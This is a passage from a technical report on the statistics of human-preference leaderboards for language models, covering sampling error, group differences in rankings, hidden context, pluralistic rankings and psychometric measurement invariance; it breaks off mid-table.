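The claim that the global ranking barely separates the models also depends on a conversion error. The paper reports a gap of 50 Elo points among the top 50 models on Arena's website and converts it to a 53% win rate. On Arena's scale, 50 points imply a 57% win rate. The paper itself equates 400 points with odds of ten to one, but its conversion table uses powers of e instead of ten. In the researchers' own fitted ranking, first and fiftieth place are 268 points apart, which implies an 82% win rate on Arena's scale.

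As a control, Moondra and colleagues also fitted rankings to random groups of votes, and the scores spread out much less than in the language groups. If small numbers were the only cause, random groups of the same size should have an equally wide spread. The result therefore supports a real effect of language, provided that the random groups were as small as the language groups and compared the same pairs of models about as often. The paper doesn't state the size of its random groups, so it is hard to know how much of the spread in the language groups could still come from small numbers.

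Even a perfectly matched control would not show why the rankings differ. Arabic speakers may want something different from an answer, or Grok-4 may write worse Arabic than its competitors. If the Arabic is worse, an English speaker who learned Arabic would vote the same way.

### Rankings for individual voters

Most people cast too few votes for anyone to rank models by a single person's preferences. An Arena dataset from January 2024 had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each, according to *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026). In *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026), Gârbacea, Wang and Tan therefore selected the 115 most active users, each with at least 25 votes, from a 2023 dataset with 13,383 voters and 20 models. They had asked an average of 59 different questions each.

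Gârbacea and colleagues ranked the models each person had judged and compared the result with the global ranking of the same models. They measured agreement with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and averages 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation was 0.43 with Elo, the rating procedure used in chess, but 0.04 with Bradley-Terry models fitted to the same votes. With Bradley-Terry, 57% of users had a correlation below 0.1. The researchers conclude that global rankings mislead most users.

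They tested these correlations against zero, which is what unrelated rankings would give. But people who agreed completely would not have a correlation of 1 either, since each person's ranking comes from so few votes. With 59 votes, each of the 20 models appears in about six comparisons. For evenly matched models, the standard error of a score based on n comparisons is about 2/√n on the Bradley-Terry scale, or 348/√n Elo points. If the true scores have a standard deviation of SD, the expected correlation between one person's ranking and the truth is roughly

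r = SD / √(SD² + SE²)

If all 115 people shared the same preferences and the models' true scores had a standard deviation of 100 points, the expected correlation between one person's ranking and the true ranking would be about 0.57 for someone with 59 votes and 0.41 for someone with 25. The observed average of 0.43 is near the bottom of that range, so the small number of votes per person could account for most of the divergence. With a standard deviation of 150 points, the expected correlations would be 0.72 and 0.56, and real disagreement could account for more of it. Ties and uneven matches would lower all four expected correlations somewhat.

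Real disagreement should reduce both the Elo and Bradley-Terry correlations, since both rankings use the same votes, so the near-zero Bradley-Terry result needs a different explanation. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that Bradley-Terry is more sensitive to individual preferences. More likely, the fit is unreliable with so few votes. As in the small language groups, a model that has won its only contest can rank above one that has won nine out of ten. A single win can't have that effect on Elo scores, which move by at most 32 points per vote in this study.

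*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) calculates how many decisive votes are needed for a 90% chance of detecting which of two Arena models people prefer. A pair with a typical margin needs 26 votes, and a pair with a margin at the tenth percentile needs about 400. Active users in Gârbacea's study each cast, on average, about one vote for every three possible pairs of models.

Some evidence suggests that individual differences aren't all noise. A neural network given each person's topics and writing style predicted their Elo scores with 35% less error than the average of other users did, and their Bradley-Terry scores with 12% less. But the test group had only 18 people, and the researchers chose the network's design by its performance on those same 18, which makes the results look better than they would on new users. If topics do predict a person's ranking, the reason may also be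 what the person asks more than how they judge.

A more direct check would be to split each person's votes in half and fit a ranking to each half. If the two rankings agree with each other no better than with the global ranking, the data contain no sign of individual taste. Another check would be to use the global ranking to simulate votes on each person's actual contests and see how low the correlations fall.

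### How few votes can change first place

Rankings can be fragile even with tens of thousands of votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change which model ranks first. Trying every combination would take too long, so they estimated each vote's influence on the gap between two models and removed the most influential votes. They confirmed each reported change by refitting the ranking without those votes, but the method can miss a smaller set that would also change the top model.

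| Data | Who decided the contests | Votes or games removed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | Game results | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena | LLM judges | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| MT-Bench | LLM judges | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| ATP tennis | Match results | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-Bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

On Chatbot Arena, removing two votes was enough to swap the first- and second-placed models, both versions of GPT-4. In both votes, the second-placed version had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. Such upsets have a large effect on Bradley-Terry scores, because a very unlikely loss lowers a model's score more than a loss to an equal. Removing three votes was enough to swap the fifth- and sixth-placed models, which changed the top five.

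These are worst cases, and losing two random votes would almost never change the leader. The result mainly reflects how close the top two models were and doesn't mean that the whole ranking is unreliable. The basketball figure supports this reading, since games have an objective winner but 17 of almost 110,000 can still decide who ranks first. MT-Bench's ranking was much harder to change, perhaps because it has only six models, expert judges and questions designed to tell models apart.

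Huang and colleagues' results are a reason to be careful when comparing which model each group ranks first. If two votes can change which model leads, two random halves of the same population could easily have different leaders. A larger change, such as Magistral's fall from second to tenth in the UK, is harder to dismiss as chance, but how much harder depends on the gaps between the scores. Reporting the difference in scores with a confidence interval would be more informative than reporting the change in rank.

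### The same prompts in five countries

Giving everyone the same prompts and responses keeps people's choice of topic out of the comparison. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that did this with 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples of 3,000 each from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for productivity hacks or for help talking to their mother, and chose the best of four short responses to each. Professional translators translated nearly all the prompts and responses into the local languages. The paper's Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons, was collected separately after the survey.

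One response was Llama 3.3's default answer. For most prompts, the researchers chose the other three to vary along one of two dimensions that political scientists use to compare cultures. The first runs from traditional values to secular and rational ones, and the second from an emphasis on economic and physical security to an emphasis on self-expression. Choosing one extreme scored 0, the other extreme 1, and the balanced response 0.5. Each person's score was the average across their choices.

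The five countries had similar distributions on both dimensions, but people within each country differed widely. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the countries were similar because the prompts were everyday and not political. The classic surveys behind the two dimensions cover subjects like religion, abortion and national pride, where countries differ more.

With 3,000 people per country, the similarity between countries is unlikely to be due to sampling error. The differences between individuals are less certain, because each person's score again depends on very few choices. Only about seven of the 20 prompts concerned each of the two dimensions, and the main analysis left out every case where someone chose the default response. Americans did so 61% of the time, which leaves them with about three choices each per dimension. If people picked at random among the three remaining responses,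 74% would still score at least 0.67 or at most 0.33, so some of the apparent variety in values is probably noise.

The countries differed much more on the default response than on the value dimensions. Americans chose the default 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%. Each country made about 60,000 choices, so sampling error can't explain a gap of 26 points. Even with identical prompts, though, the gap may reflect more than taste. The default may have lost some of its appeal in translation, or respondents in some countries may have answered less carefully, which would move their rate toward the 25% expected from choosing at random among four responses.

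Fixed prompts also have a drawback. Zhang and colleagues note that people were judging answers to questions they hadn't asked, and might use different criteria to judge answers to their own questions. For example, someone who needs to talk to their mother knows things about the situation that a survey respondent has to make up.

### What compar:IA cannot tell about its voters

The French government runs an arena, compar:IA, to collect votes from French speakers. It works much like Arena and had gathered more than 250,000 votes by February 2026, with about 89% of its data in French. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*, describe its leaderboard as "indicative rather than definitive" and explain why in detail.

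The site doesn't require an account or ask about age, education or profession. This protects privacy and makes it easy to take part, but it means nobody can reweight the votes to match the French population, as HUMAINE does for the US and UK with census data. When models perform differently, Termignon and colleagues can't tell whether particular groups of users or particular uses are responsible.

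The site's team knows that its voters are unusual. People interested in AI are more likely to visit, and many schools and universities use the site. In 2026 the team expected more than 1.5 million students to use it through a national digital-skills programme, so the mix of voters may change from year to year. Because the site publishes conversations, people avoid asking about confidential work, so few conversations cover law, healthcare or administration. The site's French identity may also lead people to ask more about French culture than they normally would with a chatbot.

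The models' settings have changed as well. Some open models originally ran without a system prompt, the instructions that usually precede a conversation, while commercial models had one. A model's score can therefore depend on when people voted on it. Termignon and colleagues are considering optional questions about users' backgrounds and separate arenas for professional use, which would allow at least basic comparisons between groups.

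### Three sources of difference

Two groups' rankings can differ because of sampling error, different prompts, or different standards of judgment. Only the last means that the groups want different things from the same answer. The studies differ in how well they control for the first two.

| Study | Groups | Data per group | Same prompts for every group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrova and colleagues | Age, ethnicity, politics | 1,848–2,636 comparisons per stratum | No |
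| Moondra and colleagues | Language, task | 50 votes or more | No |
| Gârbacea and colleagues | Individual voters | 25 votes or more | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Countries | About 60,000 choices | Yes, in translation |

Rankings can differ between groups because of sampling error, because the groups ask different questions, or because they judge the same answers differently. More votes reduce only the sampling error. If older people ask more about health, a million votes will measure the resulting difference precisely without showing whether older people judge health answers differently. Prompts can also differ in difficulty and language as well as topic, which affects the responses each group sees because models vary in how well they answer hard questions and write in each language.

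It can be hard to tell why a model ranks differently in two evaluations. Magistral, for example, ranked just below the top two of HUMAINE's 28 models but last of the 52 in Moondra's Arena ranking. Sampling error is unlikely to explain a gap this large. HUMAINE's voters were paid, lived in two countries and held conversations of several turns, while Arena's were volunteers from around the world who typed whatever they liked. Magistral also faced different opponents and may have run with different settings. Finding out whether the two groups of voters disagree about Magistral would require showing both groups the same responses to the same prompts.

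## What a changed ranking does and does not show

Suppose beginners and experts judge the same answers to the same prompts, and each group casts enough votes to rule out chance. If they rank the models differently, the groups judge differently, but that doesn't make either ranking wrong. Psychometricians have a definition that distinguishes a real difference between groups from a fault in the measure. An evaluator can apply it to preference votes after deciding what the votes should measure.

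### The definition of measurement invariance

The standard definition comes from Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, who credits it to an earlier paper by Mellenbergh. In this report's terms, a measure is invariant if

F(X | construct, group) = F(X | construct)

X is what the evaluator observes, such as a pupil's answer to a question. F is the distribution of X, meaning how likely each possible value is, and the vertical bar means "given". "Construct" stands for the person's true level of, say, arithmetic ability. "Group" can be any characteristic that sorts people, such as sex, age or ethnicity, or a combination of these. The equation has to hold at every level of the construct and for every group. When it does, a teacher who knows a pupil's arithmetic ability can't predict the pupil's answers any better by also learning the pupil's group.

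The definition allows groups to have different average scores. Suppose that in each of two schools, strong pupils get a question right 80% of the time and weak pupils 40%. If 70% of the first school's pupils are strong but only 30% of the second's, the schools will average 68% and 52%. The question is still invariant, because equally able pupils do equally well in both schools. Psychometricians call this difference impact, and *Score‐based tests for parameter instability in ordinal factor models* describes it as fundamentally different from DIF. Meredith's definition assumes that group and construct are related. *Decoding the Meaning of Factorial Invariance* (Wu, Li and Zumbo, 2007) explains that groups can differ in both the average and the spread of the construct without affecting invariance.

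The baseball question from the first section fails the definition, but an analyst can't tell this from the averages alone. A school with strong pupils who have never watched baseball could average the same on that question as a school with weaker pupils who have. This is why the definition requires comparing people who are equal on the construct. Nobody observes the construct directly, so the analyst needs something else to match people on. A later section covers the procedures for this.

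Passing an invariance test for one set of groups doesn't guarantee passing it for a finer one. Meredith warns that a test can be invariant between men and women but not once each sex is divided by age. A preference evaluation could likewise work the same way in English and French but differently for experts and beginners within each language.

Even a passed test doesn't show that the evaluator is measuring the right thing, because, as Wu and colleagues point out, the latent variable isn't the construct. Votes in two groups could reflect the same latent variable in the same way, but that variable could be a preference for long answers when the evaluator wanted to measure helpfulness.

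### One medical question, three constructs

Suppose someone asks two chatbots whether they can take ibuprofen with their blood pressure tablets. Model A replies in plain words that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and make some tablets less effective, and suggests asking a pharmacist about alternatives. Model B uses a doctor's vocabulary to explain how ibuprofen affects the kidneys and which classes of drugs it interacts with. A beginner votes for A and an expert votes for B. In Meredith's equation, X is the vote and the group is the judge's level of expertise. Whether the disagreement is a problem depends on the construct the votes are meant to measure.

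If the construct is what each group prefers, both votes can be correct. Beginners may prefer A and experts B, in which case the disagreement is impact. The evaluation could still be faulty, because a vote isn't the same as a preference. For example, beginners might be more likely than experts to pick whichever answer appears on the left, which an evaluator could detect by showing the answers in both orders. But if the evaluator defines a preference as whatever people vote for, no result could count as a fault, because the votes measure the construct perfectly by definition.

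Evaluators may instead want to know how well an answer serves the person who asked. The asker's expertise then affects which answer is better, but the judge's shouldn't matter. If the expert and the beginner each vote as if they had asked the question, they are assessing quality for different users, and both can be right. To test invariance, the evaluator has to ask both judges to assess the answers for the same user. If A is better for beginners, both judges should favour A once they know a beginner asked. If experts keep choosing B, their votes depend on their own tastes as well as on quality for the user.

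A judge who isn't told the user's context has to guess who asked. An expert might picture a colleague and a beginner might picture someone like themselves, so their votes may measure how well an answer suits the user they imagined. This could explain some of the LLM judges' reversals in the experiment by Malaviya and colleagues. Asking only beginners to judge answers for beginners doesn't fully solve the problem. If A leaves out a dangerous interaction, a beginner is unlikely to notice, so a beginner's vote for A is weak evidence that A serves beginners well.

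Factual accuracy is different because it doesn't depend on who reads the answers, so the definition requires both groups to have the same distribution of votes. Suppose the evaluator asks which answer is more accurate, and beginners choose A 70% of the time while experts choose it 20% of the time. This violates invariance, and guessing can't explain it, because guessing pulls a group's result towards 50% but not past it. At least one group must be responding systematically to something other than accuracy. The votes don't show which group it is, but checking the answers against medical references could.

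Meredith argues that bias probably comes from latent variables unrelated to the test's purpose. In this example, one such variable could be readability, if beginners find A easier to follow and mistake that for accuracy.

An unchanged ranking doesn't establish invariance either. If experts identify the more accurate answer 90% of the time and beginners only 55%, both groups rank the same model first. But that model leads by about 382 Elo points among experts and 35 among beginners, even though the models' difference in accuracy is the same for both groups. An evaluator who compared the two leads would wrongly conclude that the models are more alike when beginners use them.

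*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner et al., 2026) applies Meredith's definition to tests designed for people but given to language models, and concludes that if invariance fails, either the test is flawed or the construct is different for the two groups. The second explanation can't apply to accuracy, because the facts don't depend on the reader, but it is often hard to rule out for a vaguer construct like helpfulness. A judge asked only which answer is better may respond to personal taste, the user's needs and accuracy together, and the vote doesn't show how much each counted.

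### How the mix of voters changes the result

As with the coffee drinkers, a pooled result depends on the mix of voters. Suppose that across many medical questions, A beats B 70% of the time with beginners and 20% of the time with experts. If beginners cast a share b of the votes, A's pooled win rate is

P(A beats B) = 0.7b + 0.2(1 − b)

| Beginners' share of votes | A's pooled win rate | A's lead in Elo points |
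|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | +70 |
| 60% | 50% | 0 |
| 40% | 40% | −70 |

A leaderboard that attracts more experts over time would therefore show A getting worse, even if its answers stay the same.

If the evaluation is meant to measure what people prefer, the pooled win rate correctly describes the voters as a whole, but not beginners or experts separately. If it is meant to measure quality for the user, the pooled rate is useful only when voters judge their own needs well and the mix of voters matches the mix of users. An evaluator who recorded each voter's expertise can reweight the votes to match a different population. But if the evaluation is meant to measure accuracy, reweighting doesn't help, because at least one group's votes are measuring something else.

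As with Arena's cancelling votes, the 50% in the middle row could come from voters who disagree about A and B or from voters who are all indifferent between them.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

With more than two models, pooling has a less obvious effect. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study preference data that omits something affecting people's choices, such as the voter's identity, the criterion the voter applied or a passing error of judgment. They call this missing information hidden context. They focus on training chatbots on human preferences, but the result also applies to leaderboards because both use the Bradley-Terry model.

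They prove that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to pooled votes ranks the options by Borda count. This is a voting rule that, in their version, scores each option by its average chance of beating the others. The reason is that the best-fitting scores must satisfy the following condition for every model i:

Σ_j P_fitted(i beats j) = Σ_j P_observed(i beats j)

Each sum runs over all the other models. The fit must therefore match each model's total win rate, although it can be wrong about individual pairs. Raising a model's score raises its predicted total, so the model with the highest average win rate gets the highest score.

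The proof assumes unlimited votes, pairs drawn with equal probability and a separate score for every option. It also assumes the hidden context has the same distribution for every pair. This last assumption fails if, for example, experts mostly compare some models and beginners mostly compare others. Arena doesn't draw pairs equally often, but its 2024 method corrects for this by giving more weight to votes on pairs it was less likely to draw.

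An example from the paper has three options, here three models, and three groups of users.

| Share of users | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | A | B | C |
| 30% | B | C | A |
| 10% | C | B | A |

A beats B 60% of the time and C 60% of the time, so most users prefer A in each comparison. B beats C 90% of the time. This gives B an average win rate of 65%, compared with 60% for A and 25% for C, so the pooled ranking puts B first. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these win rates gives B a lead of about 25 Elo points and predicts that B beats A 54% of the time, but the actual rate is 40%.

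Removing C from the leaderboard would put A 70 points ahead of B. The order of two models can therefore depend on which other models are on the leaderboard, even when nobody's preferences change. This can't happen if the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly, because the other models then provide consistent evidence about the gap between A and B.

Votes also don't show how much a preference matters. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students. The same information may determine whether the low-income minority can afford college. Because each vote counts equally, the chatbot learns not to mention the grants, even though mentioning them would do more good on average.

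Votes alone can't in general show which of two answers is better on average, even with more votes or a better statistical method. Suppose one answer is worth 0 points to everyone, and the other is worth 3 points to half of users and −1 to the rest, for an average of 1. If the second answer is instead worth 1 point to half of users and −3 to the rest, its average is −1. The votes split evenly in both cases, so no method that uses only the votes can distinguish them.

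Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the pooled ranking matches the ranking by average value if people's departures from the average are independent across options and have the same distribution for each option. Some unusual distributions are exceptions. Ordinary noise in people's judgments may come close to meeting this condition. The condition fails when the missing context matters much more for some answers than for others. For example, a student's income affects the value of information about grants much more than the value of some other answers.

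Researchers tested the effect of mixing criteria on a dataset from Anthropic, in which judges chose the more helpful response in half the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. They trained one scoring model on each half and a third on both, then tested all three on pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful output from a chatbot. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful response higher in 52% of pairs, and the one trained on harmlessness did so in 4%. The figure for the model trained on both was 25%, so it applied a compromise standard that neither set of judges had been asked to use.

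The researchers also built scoring models that estimate a range of values for each response instead of a single score. These models can detect that votes mix different standards even when nobody recorded the standards. In one version, the response explained 89% of the variation in value for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the combined data. But careless voting also lowers this percentage, so a low percentage can't show why votes conflict. An evaluator would still need to record the context to find out whether experts and beginners disagree.

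### Leaderboards that represent minorities

In *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) accept that voters differ and look for a single ranking that serves more of them. They illustrate the problem with two populations ranking six models, a to f. In the first population, 60% of people rank the models in alphabetical order and 40% in reverse alphabetical order. The second population has ten groups of equal size, each with a different ranking, but all ten rank f fourth.

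In both populations, the alphabetically earlier model wins every pairing with 60% of the vote, so the Bradley-Terry model produces the same ranking for both, from a down to f. If users try the top three models, everyone in the second population will find their favourite among them, but 40% of users in the first will find only the three models they like least. Pairwise totals can't distinguish these populations, however many votes there are. Distinguishing them requires several votes from the same person or some record of who voted.

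Haghtalab and colleagues judge rankings by a property called local stability. The top k models are locally stable if, for every model a outside the top k,

P(a user prefers a to all of the top k) ≤ 1/k

In the first population, 40% of users prefer f to all of a, b and c. That is more than a third, so the top three aren't stable. Replacing c with f makes them stable, because everyone's favourite is then in the top three. A ranking is locally stable if its top k models are stable for every k, so that the list works for users who try three models and for users who try ten.

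The paper gives two ways to build such a ranking. Both repeatedly choose models for the users who are still poorly represented. The first chooses groups of models in increasing sizes, such as one, two, four and eight, and lists the groups in that order. The second adds one model at a time, each time choosing the one that leaves the fewest remaining users unsatisfied. Only the first has a proven guarantee. When the groups double in size, its bound is roughly 64/k instead of 1/k. This is at least 100% until k exceeds 64, so it guarantees nothing about the top of a leaderboard.

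The practical evidence comes from a simulation based on 2025 Arena data. The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry ranking of the top 20 models for each of the 20 largest prompt categories, then simulated users whose preferences were scattered around these rankings. When users stayed close to their category's ranking, the top four and the top five of the pooled Bradley-Terry ranking were both unstable. With more scatter, only the top five was unstable, and with the most scatter, the whole ranking was stable. Both new methods produced stable rankings in every case.

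The simulation shows that Bradley-Terry rankings can leave out sizeable groups when preferences differ about as much as they do between Arena's prompt categories. It doesn't show that Arena leaves out groups of real people, because the simulated users represent types of prompt, and a real person may ask about both code and cooking. Haghtalab and colleagues list preferences that depend on the prompt as a problem for future work.

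Using the methods on a real leaderboard would also require collecting votes differently. The number of comparisons each user has to make grows roughly in proportion to k, and most Arena users cast too few votes for that. The system also has to choose each pair based on earlier answers.

A stable ranking also means something different from an ordinary one. If f moves into third place because 40% of people like it best, its position doesn't mean it beats c, which still wins 60% of the contests between the two models. A stable ranking is useful to someone deciding which models to try. A developer who wants to know which of two models is more accurate, or by how much, still needs a measure of accuracy.

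### Why a poor fit doesn't prove that voters differ

If voters' preferences differ, a single Bradley-Terry score per model may predict the results of some pairs badly. But bad predictions alone don't show that preferences differ. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) reports such errors in 1.8 million Arena votes, and similarity between models could explain them just as well as different preferences could.

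They tested a consequence of Luce's choice axiom, which holds that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what else is available. For pairwise votes, the axiom implies the rule from the first section, that odds multiply along a chain of opponents. Choice theorists have long expected this rule to fail when two options are nearly identical. For example, two recordings of the same piece of music differ in only a few details, so listeners may consistently prefer the better one. When they compare either recording with a different kind of music, their choice depends mostly on taste, and the difference in quality hardly affects it.

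AI developers release many near-copies, such as dated versions of one model or larger and smaller models from the same generation. Bakshi and colleagues added a multiplier k to the Bradley-Terry formula for pairs of related models:

log-odds(i beats j) = k(s_i − s_j)

Unrelated pairs have k = 1 by definition. If k is above 1, the better model wins more often than the scores predict. A multiplier of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 70% to 76%.

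| Relationship between the models | Multiplier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.20–1.76 |
| Sizes within one generation | 1.26 | 1.14–1.34 |
| Other models from the same lab | 1.12 | 1.01–1.19 |

For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive contests against the smaller Llama 3 8B, but the two models' results against shared opponents imply only 60.3%. The multipliers in a set of votes from 2025 were also above 1, although that set was too small to be conclusive on its own. The figures in the table leave out ties. Counting each tie as half a win, as Arena does, lowers the multiplier for versions from 1.37 to 1.19.

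The effect on the leaderboard is small. Correcting for it moved no model by more than 8 Elo points, because about 89% of the votes compare unrelated models. The effect matters more to a developer who wants to know how often a new version beats the old one. Direct votes between the two versions measure that better than their leaderboard scores do.

One possible explanation is that two related models tend to make the same mistakes and write in the same style, so within a single vote their shared strengths and weaknesses cancel out and the remaining difference decides the result. If unrelated models have no such overlap, a multiplier of 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.47 between the random parts of two related models' appeal.

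Differences between voters can produce the same pattern. Suppose models A1 and A2 both write long answers, T writes short ones, and half the voters like long answers while the other half like short ones.

| Contest | Voters who like long answers | Voters who like short answers | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 beats A2 | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| A1 beats T | 92% | 18% | 55% |
| A2 beats T | 88% | 12% | 50% |

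Within each group, the odds multiply as the Bradley-Terry model requires. In the pooled votes, A2 is level with T and A1 beats T 55% of the time, so under the model A1 should beat A2 about 55% of the time, but it wins 62%. This happens because voters disagree about length, but someone who saw only the pooled column could conclude that voters find near-copies unusually easy to tell apart.

The two groups in this table could also be two kinds of prompt, with every voter preferring long answers for some questions and short answers for others. Bakshi and colleagues found signs of this when they tested the axiom itself with four LLM judges. Each judge chose among three answers. In some cases, two of the answers came from related models and the third from an unrelated one. In the comparison condition, an unrelated model of similar strength replaced one of the related models.

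If the axiom holds, this replacement shouldn't affect the odds of choosing the outsider over the related model that remains. Across all prompts, those odds were about 10% higher when the near-copy was present, which suggests that it took votes mainly from the related model. When choices were compared within each prompt, the average shift fell to about 3%, with a confidence interval that included zero, though two of the four judges still showed a clear shift. Related models tended to do well and badly on the same prompts, so differences between prompts probably account for part of the 10% difference.

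Bakshi and colleagues say they can't separate similarity within a vote from differences between voters. The multipliers remained after they adjusted for 20 broad topics, but they couldn't make a finer comparison with human voters because Arena collects only one vote per prompt. To separate the explanations, researchers would need a dataset in which the same people judge several pairs of answers to each prompt. If the odds multiply correctly for each kind of person on each kind of prompt, the pooled errors come from mixing people or prompts. If the odds still don't multiply correctly, similarity between the models becomes the more likely cause.

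## Levels of invariance and what each permits

Evaluators can learn more by asking judges to rate each response on several criteria, such as accuracy and clarity, than by asking for a single vote, much as HUMAINE did with its five questions. The criteria are then like questions on a school test, and each response is like a pupil taking it. Psychometricians have a standard way to test whether such ratings work the same way in two groups. It divides invariance into levels because some comparisons require more invariance than others.

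### The multi-group factor model

Suppose judges rate chatbots' answers from 1 to 7 for accuracy, clarity and tone, once on behalf of beginners and once on behalf of experts. The usual model assumes that all three ratings reflect a single construct, here the quality of the answer for the user:

rating = intercept + loading × quality + error

Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2022), in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, give the version for several groups. For criterion c in context g, it reads

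y_cg = ν_cg + λ_cg q + ε_cg

The intercept ν is the average rating for an answer of quality zero, and analysts usually place zero at the average quality in one of the contexts. The loading λ is how many points the rating rises for each extra unit of quality. The error ε covers everything else, including the judge's mistakes. If clarity has an intercept of 4 and a loading of 0.8, an answer one unit above average should get about 4.8 for clarity.

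Both the intercept and the loading can change with the context. If judges demand plainer language when the user is a beginner, equally good answers get lower clarity ratings in that context, so the clarity intercept is lower. If clarity ratings hardly rise with quality when the user is an expert, the clarity loading is lower for experts.

Analysts can't observe q, so they work from the averages and covariances of the ratings. If quality has mean α_g and variance ψ_g in context g, the model implies

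average rating on c = ν_cg + λ_cg α_g

covariance between ratings on c and d = λ_cg λ_dg ψ_g

If the average clarity rating is 4 for beginners and 5 for experts, the answers may suit experts better (a higher α), or the judges may be more generous on experts' behalf (a higher ν). The analyst can't tell which from the ratings without assuming that something is the same in both contexts.

In a preference evaluation, judges can rate the same responses in both contexts, whereas a survey of two countries has to question different people. If the average accuracy rating of those responses changes, the judging must have changed. This inference doesn't work for usefulness, which depends on the user.

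### The four levels

| Level | What must be equal across contexts | What an evaluator can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which criteria reflect which construct | Nothing yet |
| Metric | The loadings as well | How strongly quality goes with other things, such as length |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Average quality |
| Strict | The error variances as well | Average quality, as with scalar invariance |

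Configural invariance fails if, for example, accuracy and clarity rise together in answers for beginners but not in answers for experts. A single quality score would then describe only the answers for beginners. Testing this takes at least four criteria. With three, a model with one construct estimates six quantities (three loadings and three error variances) from six variances and covariances, so it will normally fit perfectly whether or not it is true. Bratt (2025), in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, had this problem with two three-question survey scales, on trust in other people and trust in political institutions, and solved it by analysing the scales together.

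With metric invariance, an evaluator can test whether an extra hundred words goes with the same gain in quality for beginners as for experts. The evaluator can also compare the size of one AI model's lead over another between the two groups, because the judges' general leniency cancels out of the difference, as it does in pairwise votes. Metric invariance fails in the last section's example, where experts and beginners pick the same winner on accuracy but by very different margins. The experts' loading in that example is about eleven times the beginners' in log-odds.

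Comparing levels, such as whether advice is as safe for vulnerable users as for others, requires scalar invariance. Kempermann and colleagues allowed their judge to be stricter for highly vulnerable users. If the judge applied that extra strictness to every answer for those users, it would be a change of intercept.

Strict invariance adds nothing for comparing averages, and Leitgöb and colleagues note that most applied studies don't test it. Comparing single scores is harder. Sočan (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, shows that two people from different groups with the same total score can have different expected values on the construct even when scalar invariance holds. In terms of AI responses, the formula is

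expected quality = (1 − ω_g) α_g + ω_g C

C is the quality that the total score would imply if ratings contained no error, and ω is the share of the variation in total scores that comes from quality. Suppose average quality is zero in both contexts, and an answer in each has C = 2. If ω is 0.9 for experts and 0.6 for beginners, the expected quality is 1.8 for the experts' answer and 1.2 for the beginners'. The beginners' figure is lower because noisier ratings make a high score more likely to be partly due to chance. The difference shrinks when ω is high in both contexts and average quality is similar, so it matters more for a single answer than for an AI model's average over hundreds of prompts.

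### How much worse a fit is too much

To test the levels, an analyst first fits the configural version, then forces the loadings to be equal, then the intercepts. Each step can only make the fit worse. The classic chi-square test asks whether the loss is larger than chance would produce, but in large samples it rejects invariance over trivial differences. Most researchers therefore look at the change in a fit index, usually the comparative fit index (CFI):

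CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²₀ − df₀)

Here χ² measures the misfit, and the degrees of freedom, df, give the misfit expected by chance. The subscript 0 marks a baseline model that treats the criteria as unrelated. If the excess misfit, χ² − df, is 5,000 for the baseline and 50 for the configural model, the CFI is 0.99. If requiring equal loadings raises the excess from 50 to 120, the CFI falls to 0.976.

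That drop of 0.014 would count against metric invariance by the usual rule, which comes from simulations by the psychologist Fang Fang Chen. According to *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* (Zercher, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015), invariance fails in samples above 300 if the CFI falls by more than 0.01 and the RMSEA, which measures misfit per degree of freedom, rises by more than 0.015. A large enough change in a third index can substitute for the rise in RMSEA.

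Researchers disagree about these numbers. *A Causal Framework for the Comparability of Latent Variables* (2024) cites a proposal to allow changes of 0.02 in the CFI and 0.03 in the RMSEA when testing metric invariance across many groups. It also warns against applying any fixed cut-off blindly, because the right value depends on sample size and model complexity. *Structural validation of a brief, multidimensional measure of psychological flexibility and inflexibility* uses 0.01 and 0.015, but acknowledges that no criteria are universally accepted.

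A fixed cut-off can also make a close result look clear. *Effects of Proctoring on Online Intelligence Measurement* compares one supervised group with two unsupervised groups on cognitive tests. The reasoning test passed at the metric and scalar levels. On the short-term memory test, constraining the loadings to be equal lowered the CFI by 0.010, which just passed, and constraining the intercepts to be equal lowered it by 0.043, which clearly failed. Average memory scores therefore aren't comparable across the groups. Perhaps some unsupervised people wrote things down, but the fit indices can't show the cause.

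### When only some criteria behave alike

Full scalar invariance is rare in survey data, so researchers often settle for partial invariance, in which some criteria have equal loadings and intercepts across contexts and others may differ. The usual minimum is two invariant criteria, which serve as anchors to put the contexts on one scale.

Suppose all loadings are 1, and the same AI models get these average ratings:

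| Criterion | Beginners | Experts |
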